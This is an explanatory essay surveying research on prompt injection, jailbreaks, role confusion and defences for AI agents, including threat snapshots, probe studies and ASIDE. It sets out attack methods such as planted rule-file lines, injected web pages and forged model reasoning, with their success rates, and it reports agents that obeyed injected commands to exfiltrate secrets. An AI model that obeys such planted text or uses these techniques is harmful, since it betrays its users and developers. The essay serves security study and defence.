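# Weaknesses of language models themselves, and how they carry over to AI agents

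## What counts as a weakness of the model rather than of its tools

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents and write software. An AI agent is a larger program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as reading a web page, editing a file or sending an email. Attackers can exploit an ordinary fault in the software through which the agent acts, such as a file tool that opens files outside its own folder. They can also exploit the way the model itself processes text, ranks instructions, refuses requests and stores its training data, and these attacks can succeed even if the tools have no faults.

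Whether a weakness lies in the model or in its tools affects who can fix it and how. A programmer can close a hole in a file tool by adding a check. It is much less clear how to fix a model that has followed an instruction it should have ignored, since its developers trained it to follow instructions. In a working agent, the two kinds of fault are usually mixed together, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the parts fit together.

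### How a model's text becomes an action

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes many rounds of this. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as "a machine for continuing text" that depends entirely on its context, which is all the text it receives for one call.

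The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers show the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) when it makes mistakes. This produces a base model, which continues text competently but may well follow a question with another question. In post-training, developers train the model to answer. They use instruction tuning, which trains it further on requests paired with good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises others. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests, so that the model tends to refuse them. Obedience and refusal are therefore both tendencies in the weights, rather than the result of a separate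 routine that looks up a rule.

Chat products also label each part of the context with a role, which marks it as coming from the system, the developer, the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier output) or a tool. The model receives these labels as tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, so it can misjudge where a piece of text came from.

On its own, a model only outputs text. Some of that text may be a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as open a file or send a message. Engineers call the software that carries out these requests the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, states that "an agent is a model plus a harness." Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and harness together. A bad result does not by itself show which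 of them failed.

### Why one call can stand for the whole run

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, gave this arrangement a formal shape that makes it possible to look at the model alone. They call the model inside an agent its backbone and write it as a function *m* from contexts to outputs. The harness supplies the rest of the loop:

1. An input processor turns the user's request into a first context, C₁, and the model returns a first output, O₁ = m(C₁).
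2. A stopping condition inspects the current output, Oₜ, and the number of steps so far, t.
3. If the run goes on, a processing function executes any tool calls in Oₜ and builds the next context, Cₜ₊₁. The model returns Oₜ₊₁ = m(Cₜ₊₁), and the stopping condition takes its turn again.
4. Once the run stops, a response processor turns the last output into the reply that the user sees.

For example, a user might ask a coding assistant for a sorting algorithm. The input processor gathers the relevant files, the team's coding standards and the developer's standing instructions. The model writes some code and may include a request to search the documentation. The processing function runs the search and puts the result and everything before it into a new context. This continues until the code works or the assistant reaches its step limit.

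The model retains nothing between calls. Its apparent memory is text that the harness stores and supplies again, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly lists short-term, working and long-term memory among the harness's duties. Some services cache earlier text to save computation, but Bazinska and colleagues point out that the model would behave the same if it received the full context every time. To study what the model will do at step seven, a researcher therefore needs only C₇, because earlier steps affect the model only so far as C₇ records them. The researcher can give the same C₇ to another model and compare the outputs. Models choose tokens partly at random, so one comparison proves little, and Bazinska and colleagues ran each attack five times.

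### A definition of model vulnerability

On this basis, they define an LLM vulnerability as a weakness that lets an attacker who controls part of the context at some step manipulate the model's output or alter the course of the agent's run. In symbols, the attacker inserts an attack *a* into Cₜ to produce a poisoned context, and the exploit succeeds if the model's output from that context differs from Oₜ, the output in normal operation.

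Taken literally, this definition is too broad. If a hotel lowers the price on its web page and a travel agent program recommends that hotel as a result, the hotel has controlled part of the context and changed the output, but nothing has gone wrong. The attacker's objective rules such cases out, and Bazinska and colleagues add it only in the threat snapshot, the unit of study they build on the definition.

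A threat snapshot describes an agent and a threat to it. The description of the agent covers its purpose, what it is doing at the chosen moment, and the full context the model would receive if nobody had interfered. The description of the threat classifies the attack by its route, its objective and the function of the model it affects. It also specifies how the attack text enters the context and how to score the output, from 0 to 1, by how closely it matches what the attacker wanted. In one snapshot, a travel planner has just fetched several web pages and is writing a seven-day itinerary for Armenia. An attacker controls one of the pages and wants the itinerary to include a phishing link, so the score measures how much of that link appears in the output. The test needs only the context and the model, not a browser or a working travel site.

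Bazinska and colleagues represent longer attacks as chains of snapshots. In their example of a trading system, a research agent reads the web and a more privileged agent buys and sells based on its reports. One snapshot covers the web page that corrupts the report, and another covers the report that triggers a purchase. They suggest taking the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on the overall risk, because attackers have other routes. For that particular chain, though, the lowest score looks more like an upper bound. If two steps each succeed half the time, independently of one another, both succeed together only a quarter of the time.

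The method's inventors acknowledge that a snapshot measures only how a poisoned document affects the model once the document is in the context. It doesn't measure how likely the harness is to retrieve such a document, which is a property of the whole system.

### Insecure features

Bazinska and colleagues hold that weaknesses of this kind are better understood as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched". They argue that a model is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, but whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the setting and cannot be determined from its wording alone. A model that can follow legitimate instructions can therefore follow illegitimate ones too.

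Many coding assistants, for example, read rule files in which a team states how it wants its code to look, and the team wants the assistant to obey them. An attacker who gets a line into one of these files gives instructions in the same place and in the same form as the team. Making the assistant stop obeying rule files would remove the feature.

The argument explains where the weakness comes from, but it does not show that training cannot reduce it. Bazinska and colleagues themselves found large differences between models facing identical attacks. Some instructions also depend less on their setting than others. Hardly any team wants its code to send a user's private settings to an unknown server, and a model could learn to refuse that request whoever appears to be making it.

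### Jailbreaks, injections and how they arrive

People often confuse two terms for attacks on models, jailbreaking and prompt injection. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes them in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt from its developer. If the application doesn't join the two, he doesn't count the attack as prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) draw the line less sharply in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. They define injection as getting a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions, and a jailbreak can be one of its goals.

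Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in whose rules they break. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its training or its provider's rules forbid, and the attacker is typically the user. A prompt injection gets a model to treat a piece of text as having authority that its source lacks. For example, forwarding an email breaks no provider's rule when the owner of the mailbox wants it done. If an agent forwards the same email because of an instruction on a stranger's web page, the action is wrong only because the stranger had no authority to request it.

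An attack can be delivered directly or indirectly, whatever its aim. In direct delivery, the attacker addresses the model as its user. In indirect delivery, the attacker leaves the text in something the model will read later, such as a website, a document, an entry in the agent's memory, or the description of a tool. In one snapshot in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, a user coaxes a mental-health chatbot into using profanity, which is a direct jailbreak. The planted travel page is an example of indirect injection.

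Under Willison's definition, every prompt injection involves the harness, because the harness joins untrusted text to the developer's prompt. It can hardly avoid this, since a program that summarises email, for example, has to put the email into the context. This makes an attack possible, but whether a sentence in the email functions as information or as a command depends on how the model responds.

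### Software flaws that need a model

People who study public records of software flaws face the same sorting problem. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 such records for 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers reconstructed how the exploits worked and judged 2,772 of the records to be unrelated to language models. Of the other 116, only 41 were "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, meaning that the exploit works only if a model takes part. The remaining 75 are in software built around models and can be exploited without a model running. In one example outside the 41, a crafted model file can run an attacker's code on the computer that loads it, before the model has produced any tokens.

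In 20 of the 41 cases, the most common pattern, software executes code or expressions the model has written. Seven cases involve database queries the model has written, and another seven involve its choice of a tool or of the values it passes to one. In the last seven, software displays or interprets the model's output unsafely. Just over half of the 41 are rated "critical", a larger share than among the 75, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the gap.

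The 41 flaws should not be counted as weaknesses in models, because Ma and colleagues looked for the repairs in the applications' code and found them there. Their security tests replay harmful outputs prepared in advance and do not examine whether a live model could be made to produce them. They study how a model's output leads to damage, while Bazinska and colleagues study how an attacker's text leads to that output. A collection of patched software flaws also cannot show how often models follow an attacker's text, because that tendency does not come from a faulty line of code that a patch could correct.

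### Three tests of attribution

Sorting attacks by the component they enter does not settle the question either, because the part that needs repair may be elsewhere. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers and sorts the weaknesses into four layers: perception, brain, action and interaction. It places prompt injection in the perception layer, where hostile text comes in, but traces the insecurity of agents to weak isolation, which lets a fault in one layer spread to the others. Three tests come closer to identifying the cause, although each can mislead.

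One test is whether the weakness exists when the model has no tools. Four of the ten agents in the snapshots of Bazinska and colleagues have none. One is a cycling coach whose confidential instructions the attacker wants to read. If that attack succeeds, no tool can be to blame. If an attack fails without tools, that is weaker evidence about the model. For example, an attack meant to trigger an unauthorised email can't work without an email tool, but the model may be just as likely to send the email when it has one.

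**Does the weakness change when only the model changes?** In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six web-agent harnesses with seven models each. They counted an attack as resisted only if the agent had shown it could perform the action in a harmless version of the task. In the Skyvern 2.0 harness, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 78% of attacks and GPT-4o resisted 43%. In the Agent-E harness the order reversed, with Claude at 75% and GPT-4o at 84%. The harness, the model and the combination of the two all had statistically significant effects. Swapping the model can therefore show that the model matters, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the harness.

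The converse experiment gives a similar result. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the same model on the same malicious code repository in two coding harnesses. The model detected the danger in 10 of 10 runs in the first harness and 9 of 30 in the second. On a variant of the attack, it did better in the second harness.

Swapping one model for another calls for care for other reasons too. Developers reportedly train some models for use with particular harnesses, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), so a replacement model may start at a disadvantage. A commercial model also usually comes with its provider's own filters, so swapping the model changes those too. Most importantly, a weakness common to all models would remain after every swap, so although a changed result is evidence that the weakness lies in the model, an unchanged result does not rule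 that out.

One test is whether the harm still occurs when every tool works as specified. If an email tool sends the message it was given to the address it was given, and the harm still occurs, the tool is not defective. A case reported by Wu and colleagues is harder to classify. Agents took unsafe actions even on web pages that contained no attack text. An agent choosing a course, for example, might enter a credit card number in a form that asked for one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the harness, which could not check whether the action served the user's goal. That seems only half right. The harness did lack a safeguard, but the model made the poor choice that the safeguard would have caught.

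### The coding assistant, three ways

In another of Bazinska and colleagues' snapshots, a development team downloads a rule file from a public repository, and someone has planted a line in it. While reviewing a colleague's changes, the assistant proposes a "fix" that would send the user's private settings to an outside server. The text the assistant wrote is already harmful, even though the assistant has called no tool.

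Suppose instead that the rule file is clean, but the assistant's file tool accepts any path without checking that it stays inside the project. Anyone who can reach the tool through its ordinary interface can read or overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Programmers knew this flaw as path traversal long before language models existed. Ma and colleagues cite an instance in Open WebUI, an interface for running models, among the flaws that involve no action by the model.

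A weakness can lie partly in the model and partly in its tools. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, once passed database queries written by a model straight to the database, and a malicious query could create files on the host computer. An attack required both a model that someone could induce to write such a query and software that would run it without restriction.

| Case | Works with no tools? | Depends on the model? | Survives if tools work as specified? | Where the weakness lies |
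|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned rule file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Model |
| File tool that ignores paths | No | No | No | Tool |
| Unrestricted database query | The query does, the damage does not | Yes, for the query | The query does, the damage does not | Both |

Ma and colleagues had an AI repair agent try to fix the LlamaIndex flaw. The agent blocked queries that contained certain dangerous words, which also blocked harmless queries where one of those words was part of a name. The library's developers instead configured the database to deny the dangerous action itself, so a model may still write the malicious query, but the database will not carry it out. Using a better model without this patch would have left the flaw in place, and a later model that was easier to manipulate could have been used to exploit it.

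In some mixed cases, no part is broken. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a reported vulnerability in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, when connected to a Supabase database. The agent treated text from outside users like commands from people it had reason to trust, so a stranger's text could trigger database operations with the agent's full permissions. The database tool may have done everything its specification promised, but the specification gave the agent more power than was safe for a program that reads strangers' text. Anyone applying the third test takes the specification for granted, so the test cannot catch this problem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

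## Why models confuse instructions with the text they read

An agent that summarises email should follow the user's request and treat the email only as text to summarise. But its model receives both as one sequence of tokens and has to infer which part is instructions and which is text to summarise.

### One sequence of tokens

The harness joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into one string, with a role label on each. A program called a tokeniser cuts the string into tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger wrote it in an email.

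Any difference has to appear later, in the model's stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from the positions before it. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. The hidden state for "send" can therefore reflect the label in front of the email, but it also reflects the words of the email through the same mechanism, and the model's weights determine how much each counts. Models therefore have no hard boundary between instructions and data, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) note in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*.

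*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces role labels to a formatting trick. Early models often continued a question instead of answering it, so people labelled the lines "User" and "Assistant" to get an answer. The labels were never designed as a security barrier. Developers later replaced those words with special tokens that software inserts, and now train models to give some roles priority over others.

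Databases once had a similar problem and largely solved it. Early web applications built a database command by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of it, so an attacker could type input that the database read as a further command. A parameterised query sends the command and the input separately. The application first sends a command with an empty slot, such as a request for all customers whose name equals the value in the slot, and the database parses this command and fixes its structure. The database then compares the visitor's input with the names in its table and never parses it as a command, whatever its wording. Processors offer a comparable protection by marking regions of memory as data that they will not execute. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) cite both precedents in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* and point out that language models have nothing equivalent.

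A role label is only evidence about where text came from, and the model can weigh it against other evidence. An experiment without any attacker shows the effect of such evidence on current models. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, imitated users who paste a text, ask for it to be edited, and type a casual remark underneath. They counted how often the remark ended up inside the edited text. One model turned "I barely slept last night" into a sentence of the technical question it was supposed to polish. With the remark on the next line, the rate across 20 models ran from 7.7% to 66.7%. These are the rates for the three most advanced models:

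| Model | Remark on the next line | Blank line before the remark | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 0% |

Markers helped a great deal, and an explicit instruction helped further, but nobody in this experiment was trying to defeat them. The markers also contained a suffix that never occurred in the pasted text, so the remaining errors did not come from a forged or ambiguous marker. When the remark resembled the pasted text, such as a code comment typed below some code, 17 of the 20 models treated it as part of that text significantly more often. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 56% of the time. Panthi and colleagues caution that these remarks differed from the casual ones in meaning as well as in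 form.

### Measuring the separation

The same confusion can make an agent follow requests in the text it reads. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, the developer of an email assistant tells it to summarise messages and never to act on requests in them. A coworker, meaning no harm, emails the user about a team-building event and asks them to reply with the subject "Confirm". The model, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3, issues a tool call that sends the reply.

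Zverev and colleagues set out to measure how well a model avoids this. They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*, that returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. They then take a short extra task *x* and place it first in the data and then in the instruction. The separation score is the average difference this makes:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

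D is any measure of how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of instruction, data and extra task. A model that simply joined its two inputs would receive *s*, *x* and *d* in the same order both times, so its outputs would be identical and its score would be zero. A model that carried out *x* only when it appeared in the instruction would behave very differently in the two cases and score highly.

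Nobody can compute this score directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues replaced it with a test that needs only the text of the answers. Each extra task has a one-word answer, called the witness, that would rarely appear by accident. In one item, the model must judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the request instead of analysing it. Some requests are more insistent, such as one Willison reproduces in *SEP Dataset*, which is labelled a "priority question" and asks which river runs through London.

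The practical score counts only the items for which the model gives the witness when the request is in the instruction. It is the share of those items for which the witness disappears when the request moves to the data. Suppose a model gives the witness for 80 of 100 items when the request is in the instruction, and for 60 of those 80 when the request is in the data. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility, the share of all items for which it answers the request in the instruction, is 80%.

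Zverev and colleagues ran nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 9,160 such items. Scores ranged from 13.3% for a small Phi-3 model to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. Larger or newer models often did worse than others in the same family, perhaps because they were better at doing two tasks at once. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they partly reflected an ambiguity in the test. The researchers put the instruction in the system role and the data in the user role, but developers train models to answer users, so a model that answered a question in the data was doing what it had been trained to do.

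Telling GPT-4 which block held its task and which held only data raised its score from 20.8% to 95.3%. This suggests that much of its low score came from the ambiguity, although GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it helped write the test items. It still carried out hundreds of requests embedded in the data. For the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, better prompts raised the average score only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Further training raised it to about 96%, but average utility, measured by whether a model answers a stray question in the instruction, fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. The drop suggests that the models had partly learned to ignore stray questions wherever they appeared.

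### Text that sounds like another role

We can't tell from a low separation score why a model obeyed an embedded request. The model's hidden states may not have distinguished the document from the user's words, or they may have distinguished them without that affecting the output. To find out, Ye and colleagues examined the hidden states with linear probes, which are simple classifiers. Their probes take the hidden state of one token and return a probability for each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning, which many models write out before they answer.

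If such a probe were trained on ordinary conversations, it could identify roles by style rather than by label, because user messages read like questions and a model's reasoning has its own style. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of the five labels, which made 1,250 sequences. Because the words in the five versions were identical, the probe could distinguish them only by the labels' effect on the hidden states. They discarded the hidden states of the label tokens themselves and added filler so that a token's position would not reveal its role. They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

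They first applied a probe to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning tokens an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all the labels removed, the average was 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in a user label, as if a user had typed all of it, the average was still 85%, and the probe gave the same tokens only a 2% probability of being user text.

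The first test used only one conversation, so they repeated it with 200 conversations and four models. They moved text written by users from a user label to a tool label, where an agent would encounter an injected command. The probability of "user" fell from between 84% and 99.7%, depending on the model, to between 76% and 88%. It should have fallen to nearly zero if the label alone determined it.

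Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. A role's label shifts the hidden states in one direction, and text in the style of that role shifts them in the same direction, with a larger effect. But this kind of probe finds only one such direction for each role, so the true label may still be encoded elsewhere in the hidden state, where later layers could use it.

Researchers tested whether this confusion affects behaviour by attacking models with forged reasoning. The attack adds a passage that imitates the target model's own reasoning and argues for complying with a request the model would otherwise refuse. On a set of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time, whether the requests were plain or used standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the success rate ranged from 17% to 52% on the three GPT-5 models and exceeded 80% on the other three.

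The style of the forged passages mattered far more than the quality of their arguments. Plainly absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), but when a second model rewrote the passages in ordinary prose with the same arguments, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries registered as reasoning at 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages.

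Ye and colleagues then sorted 626 of these attempts by how strongly the forged text registered as reasoning on the probe. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. The set mixed original and rewritten passages, so this trend partly repeats the previous result. The rewriting shows that style affects whether an attempt succeeds, but it is weaker evidence that style works through the feature the probe measures, because a rewrite changes many things at once.

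In their agent experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained a command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The attacker's command stayed the same, but the text around it took 212 forms. Some stated that the command came from the user, some imitated the role labels of other models, and some were meaningless filler. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the model registered the command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it did so most strongly. Forms that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by this measure.

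To check whether these forms were better attacks for some unrelated reason, Ye and colleagues used a statistical model that held the declared role constant. The probe's reading still predicted success. They estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in the probe's probability of "user" multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

Position can have the same effect as style. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the context registered as system text at close to 100%, while a correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens later registered at only 5%.

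Ye and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, which their evidence supports less directly: they argue that models which resist ordinary injections do so by recognising familiar attacks, not by keeping track of where text came from. In their tests, ordinary injections into agents succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where 26% succeeded, while forged reasoning succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time on all of them. We would expect this if the models had learned to spot only familiar attacks. But the probes covered only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 agent attempts covered only the smallest. The researchers could not inspect the hidden states of the closed models.

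Gupta and Tembey provide a partial check on two other models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They adapted the role probe to measure how much untrusted text resembled system text, and compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless inputs. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe reached 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed. The association with success therefore appears in both models, but a method that measures how far attention shifts from the user's task to the untrusted text did better, reaching 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack may explain part of the pattern.

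### The inseparability theorem

Better training might reduce role confusion. Whether it could ever eliminate it is the subject of a theorem that Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, present. They consider what they call control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. They want these decisions to depend on what untrusted text means and never on how someone has written or encoded it. Their name for this property is semantic-faithful control. The theorem rests on three premises:

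1. Untrusted text enters the computation that produces control decisions. This holds for any model that reads documents, because attention has to draw on the document.
2. The model can recover the origin of text only from representations that trusted and untrusted text share, and these overlap.
3. People can express the same meaning in an unlimited number of ways, and the model learns to treat them alike only from a finite number of examples.

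From these premises, Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside the model can guarantee semantic-faithful control for every input.

The second premise has a precise form. Imagine seeing one hidden state and having to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when each is equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can achieve is

P = ½(1 − TV)

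TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of hidden states, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of states. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, so no guess can beat chance, and 1 when they don't overlap at all, so a perfect guess is possible.

For example, suppose hidden states came in only two kinds, A and B. Trusted text produces A 95% of the time, and untrusted text produces A 5% of the time. The difference is 0.9, so P = ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.05. The best strategy, guessing "trusted" for every A and "untrusted" for every B, is wrong 5% of the time.

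This formula is textbook statistics, but whether TV must be below 1 in a language model is contested. It must be for embeddings, because a word has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a user's message. Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on the tokeniser. They assume, without proof, that hidden states in later layers overlap too. They argue that complete separation would leave a model unable to process user input in the same space as its instructions, but this does not follow. A hidden state depends on everything before it, including the role label, so a model could in principle mark the origin of the text at every position and still process the words normally.

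To support the assumption, they compared the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 leaked system prompts and 300 user messages, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It was 0.61 at the first layer they examined, peaked at 0.91, and fell to 0.76 at the last. But system prompts and user messages also differ in subject, length and style, so the statistic may largely reflect those differences rather than the difference in role. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by placing identical text under different labels. The statistic also cannot show that the two distributions overlap, since distributions that never overlap can produce a moderate value.

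Even if every premise holds, the theorem rules out only a guarantee, so a low failure rate remains possible. It sets no minimum for the attack success rate, and a 5% error in guessing the origin of one hidden state does not mean that 5% of attacks succeed. In a small test by Pant and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques. The proof is strongest as a statement about certification. A finite number of training examples cannot establish that a model will treat every rewording alike, but this does not show that the model will fail on one of them. The result still matters for security because attackers choose their text. A small average error offers little protection when they can search for wording that makes untrusted text resemble trusted text.

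The theorem's property, semantic-faithful control, also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every injected command, whatever its form, would satisfy the property perfectly, yet any attacker could take it over. A model could also violate the property without any attacker gaining anything, for example by answering a plain question but refusing the same question in a scrambled encoding. Pant and colleagues present the impossibility of perfect injection prevention as a corollary, but that step needs an argument connecting the two properties more closely.

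The theorem does not cover designs that enforce a separation between trusted and untrusted text. One such design processes the two in separate networks that exchange only limited information, and another prevents control decisions from attending to untrusted text. The theorem also does not cover software outside the model that decides which tool calls may run. Pant and colleagues also exempt models that mark each token's origin in a way nobody can forge by writing text, such as ASIDE.

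### Marking data in its embeddings

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave each token two possible embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. They derived the second set from the first by a fixed rotation, because learning it separately would have required many new weights and a great deal of labelled text. The rotation splits the numbers in an embedding into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This preserves the distances between embeddings, so words with similar embeddings stay close together after the rotation.

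The harness marks which tokens are data, and these are rotated before the model's first layer. Even if an email contains a fake role label or a false claim to be from the user, its tokens are still rotated. An existing model must learn what the rotation means, so Zverev and colleagues trained models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, inputs and answers, none of which contained an attack.

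They compared the results with those from the same models, trained on the same examples with special tokens and a prompt to mark the data. Rotation raised the separation score by 12.3 (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 (Mistral 7B) percentage points, with little change in the quality of answers. It also reduced the average success rate of indirect injections on all four test sets, including from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. However, Llama 2 13B became slightly more vulnerable to attacks in the test set based on code.

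Two further experiments connect these gains to the rotation. In the first, linear probes could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens in the rotated embeddings, while ordinary models needed several layers before the distinction became reliable. So ordinary models do develop some internal record of where text came from, even if it doesn't always determine what they do. In the second, Zverev and colleagues gave an injected request the embeddings of an instruction, without changing its words, and a trained ASIDE model carried it out almost twice as often.

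ASIDE's embeddings for instructions and data are fully distinguishable, and its models still process documents well, which weakens the argument that such a separation would make a model useless. The mark this puts on tokens cannot be forged, but rotated tokens still pass through the same attention as all the others, and the weights determine what the model does with them. ASIDE may fall outside the theorem's premises, but it still lacks the guarantee that the theorem denies to other models, as the attacks that succeeded against it confirm.

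Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, in single exchanges, with attacks not adapted to the defence. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped invent ASIDE, later applied it to gpt-oss-20b in *Heads of Security*. As an agent, the model mostly failed to produce usable tool calls. It completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, and almost none in three other sets. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, its accuracy barely changed when it received the questions alone, but fell from 68% to 52% when five worked examples came first. Shilov and colleagues suspect the retraining, which used only single exchanges, so the rotation itself may not be at fault.

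Their own design keeps the original weights unchanged and alters how attention handles untrusted text. Attention is split across many parallel units called heads, and each head learns factors between 0 and 1 that scale the attention it gives to text from each source. If a head would otherwise divide its attention equally between the user's request and a web page, factors of 1 and 0.1 give the request about 91% and the page 9%. Other heads can still attend to the page normally, so the model can still summarise it.

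On gpt-oss-20b, this approach needs only 18,432 new numbers, and accuracy with five worked examples stayed at 67%. An attack that trains a second model to write injections succeeded up to 97% of the time against the unprotected model and at most 10% of the time against the protected one. Attackers with access to the weights could still succeed 50% of the time, but this took about three times as much computation as it did against the unprotected model.

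Both designs depend on the harness correctly identifying which text is data. This is easy when an agent summarises a web page, but harder when a user asks a coding agent to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation, because the document is then supposed to supply instructions. In the poisoned rule file that Bazinska and colleagues studied, the harness would label the attacker's line as an instruction, along with the team's own rules, so neither design would treat it as data.

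## Teaching models whose instructions come first

Developers can redesign a model's embeddings to keep untrusted text from acting as a command, but they more often leave the architecture alone and train the model to obey some roles over others. This ordering is called an instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more trusted role.

### From three levels to four

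Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared language models to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges, and they wanted to do the same for instructions. They ranked system messages, which then came from an application's developer, above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs such as web pages.

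Under this ranking, a model should still follow users' instructions that don't conflict with the developer's. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, because nothing in the developer's instructions forbids it. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. A demand to sell the user a car for one dollar is misaligned, and the chatbot should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

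"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained models on two kinds of lower-ranking instructions: aligned ones, which fit the higher-ranking instructions, and misaligned ones, which don't. For aligned instructions, it split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, put the parts in different roles, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, it trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained this way was 63% better at keeping its system message confidential than a version trained without these examples. It also resisted jailbreaks over 30% better, although the training data contained none. But it refused some harmless questions about its system message and some harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

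OpenAI later split the top level in two. System messages now come from the model's provider, and developer messages come from whoever builds a product on the model. The order of priority is system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer wants it to help without giving away answers. If a student asks for just the answer, the tutor should start factoring the equation instead.

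In the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, the lowest level includes quoted text, attached files and tool outputs. Under the first version, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should by default treat instructions in these sources as information rather than commands.

### The rule, with a secret PIN

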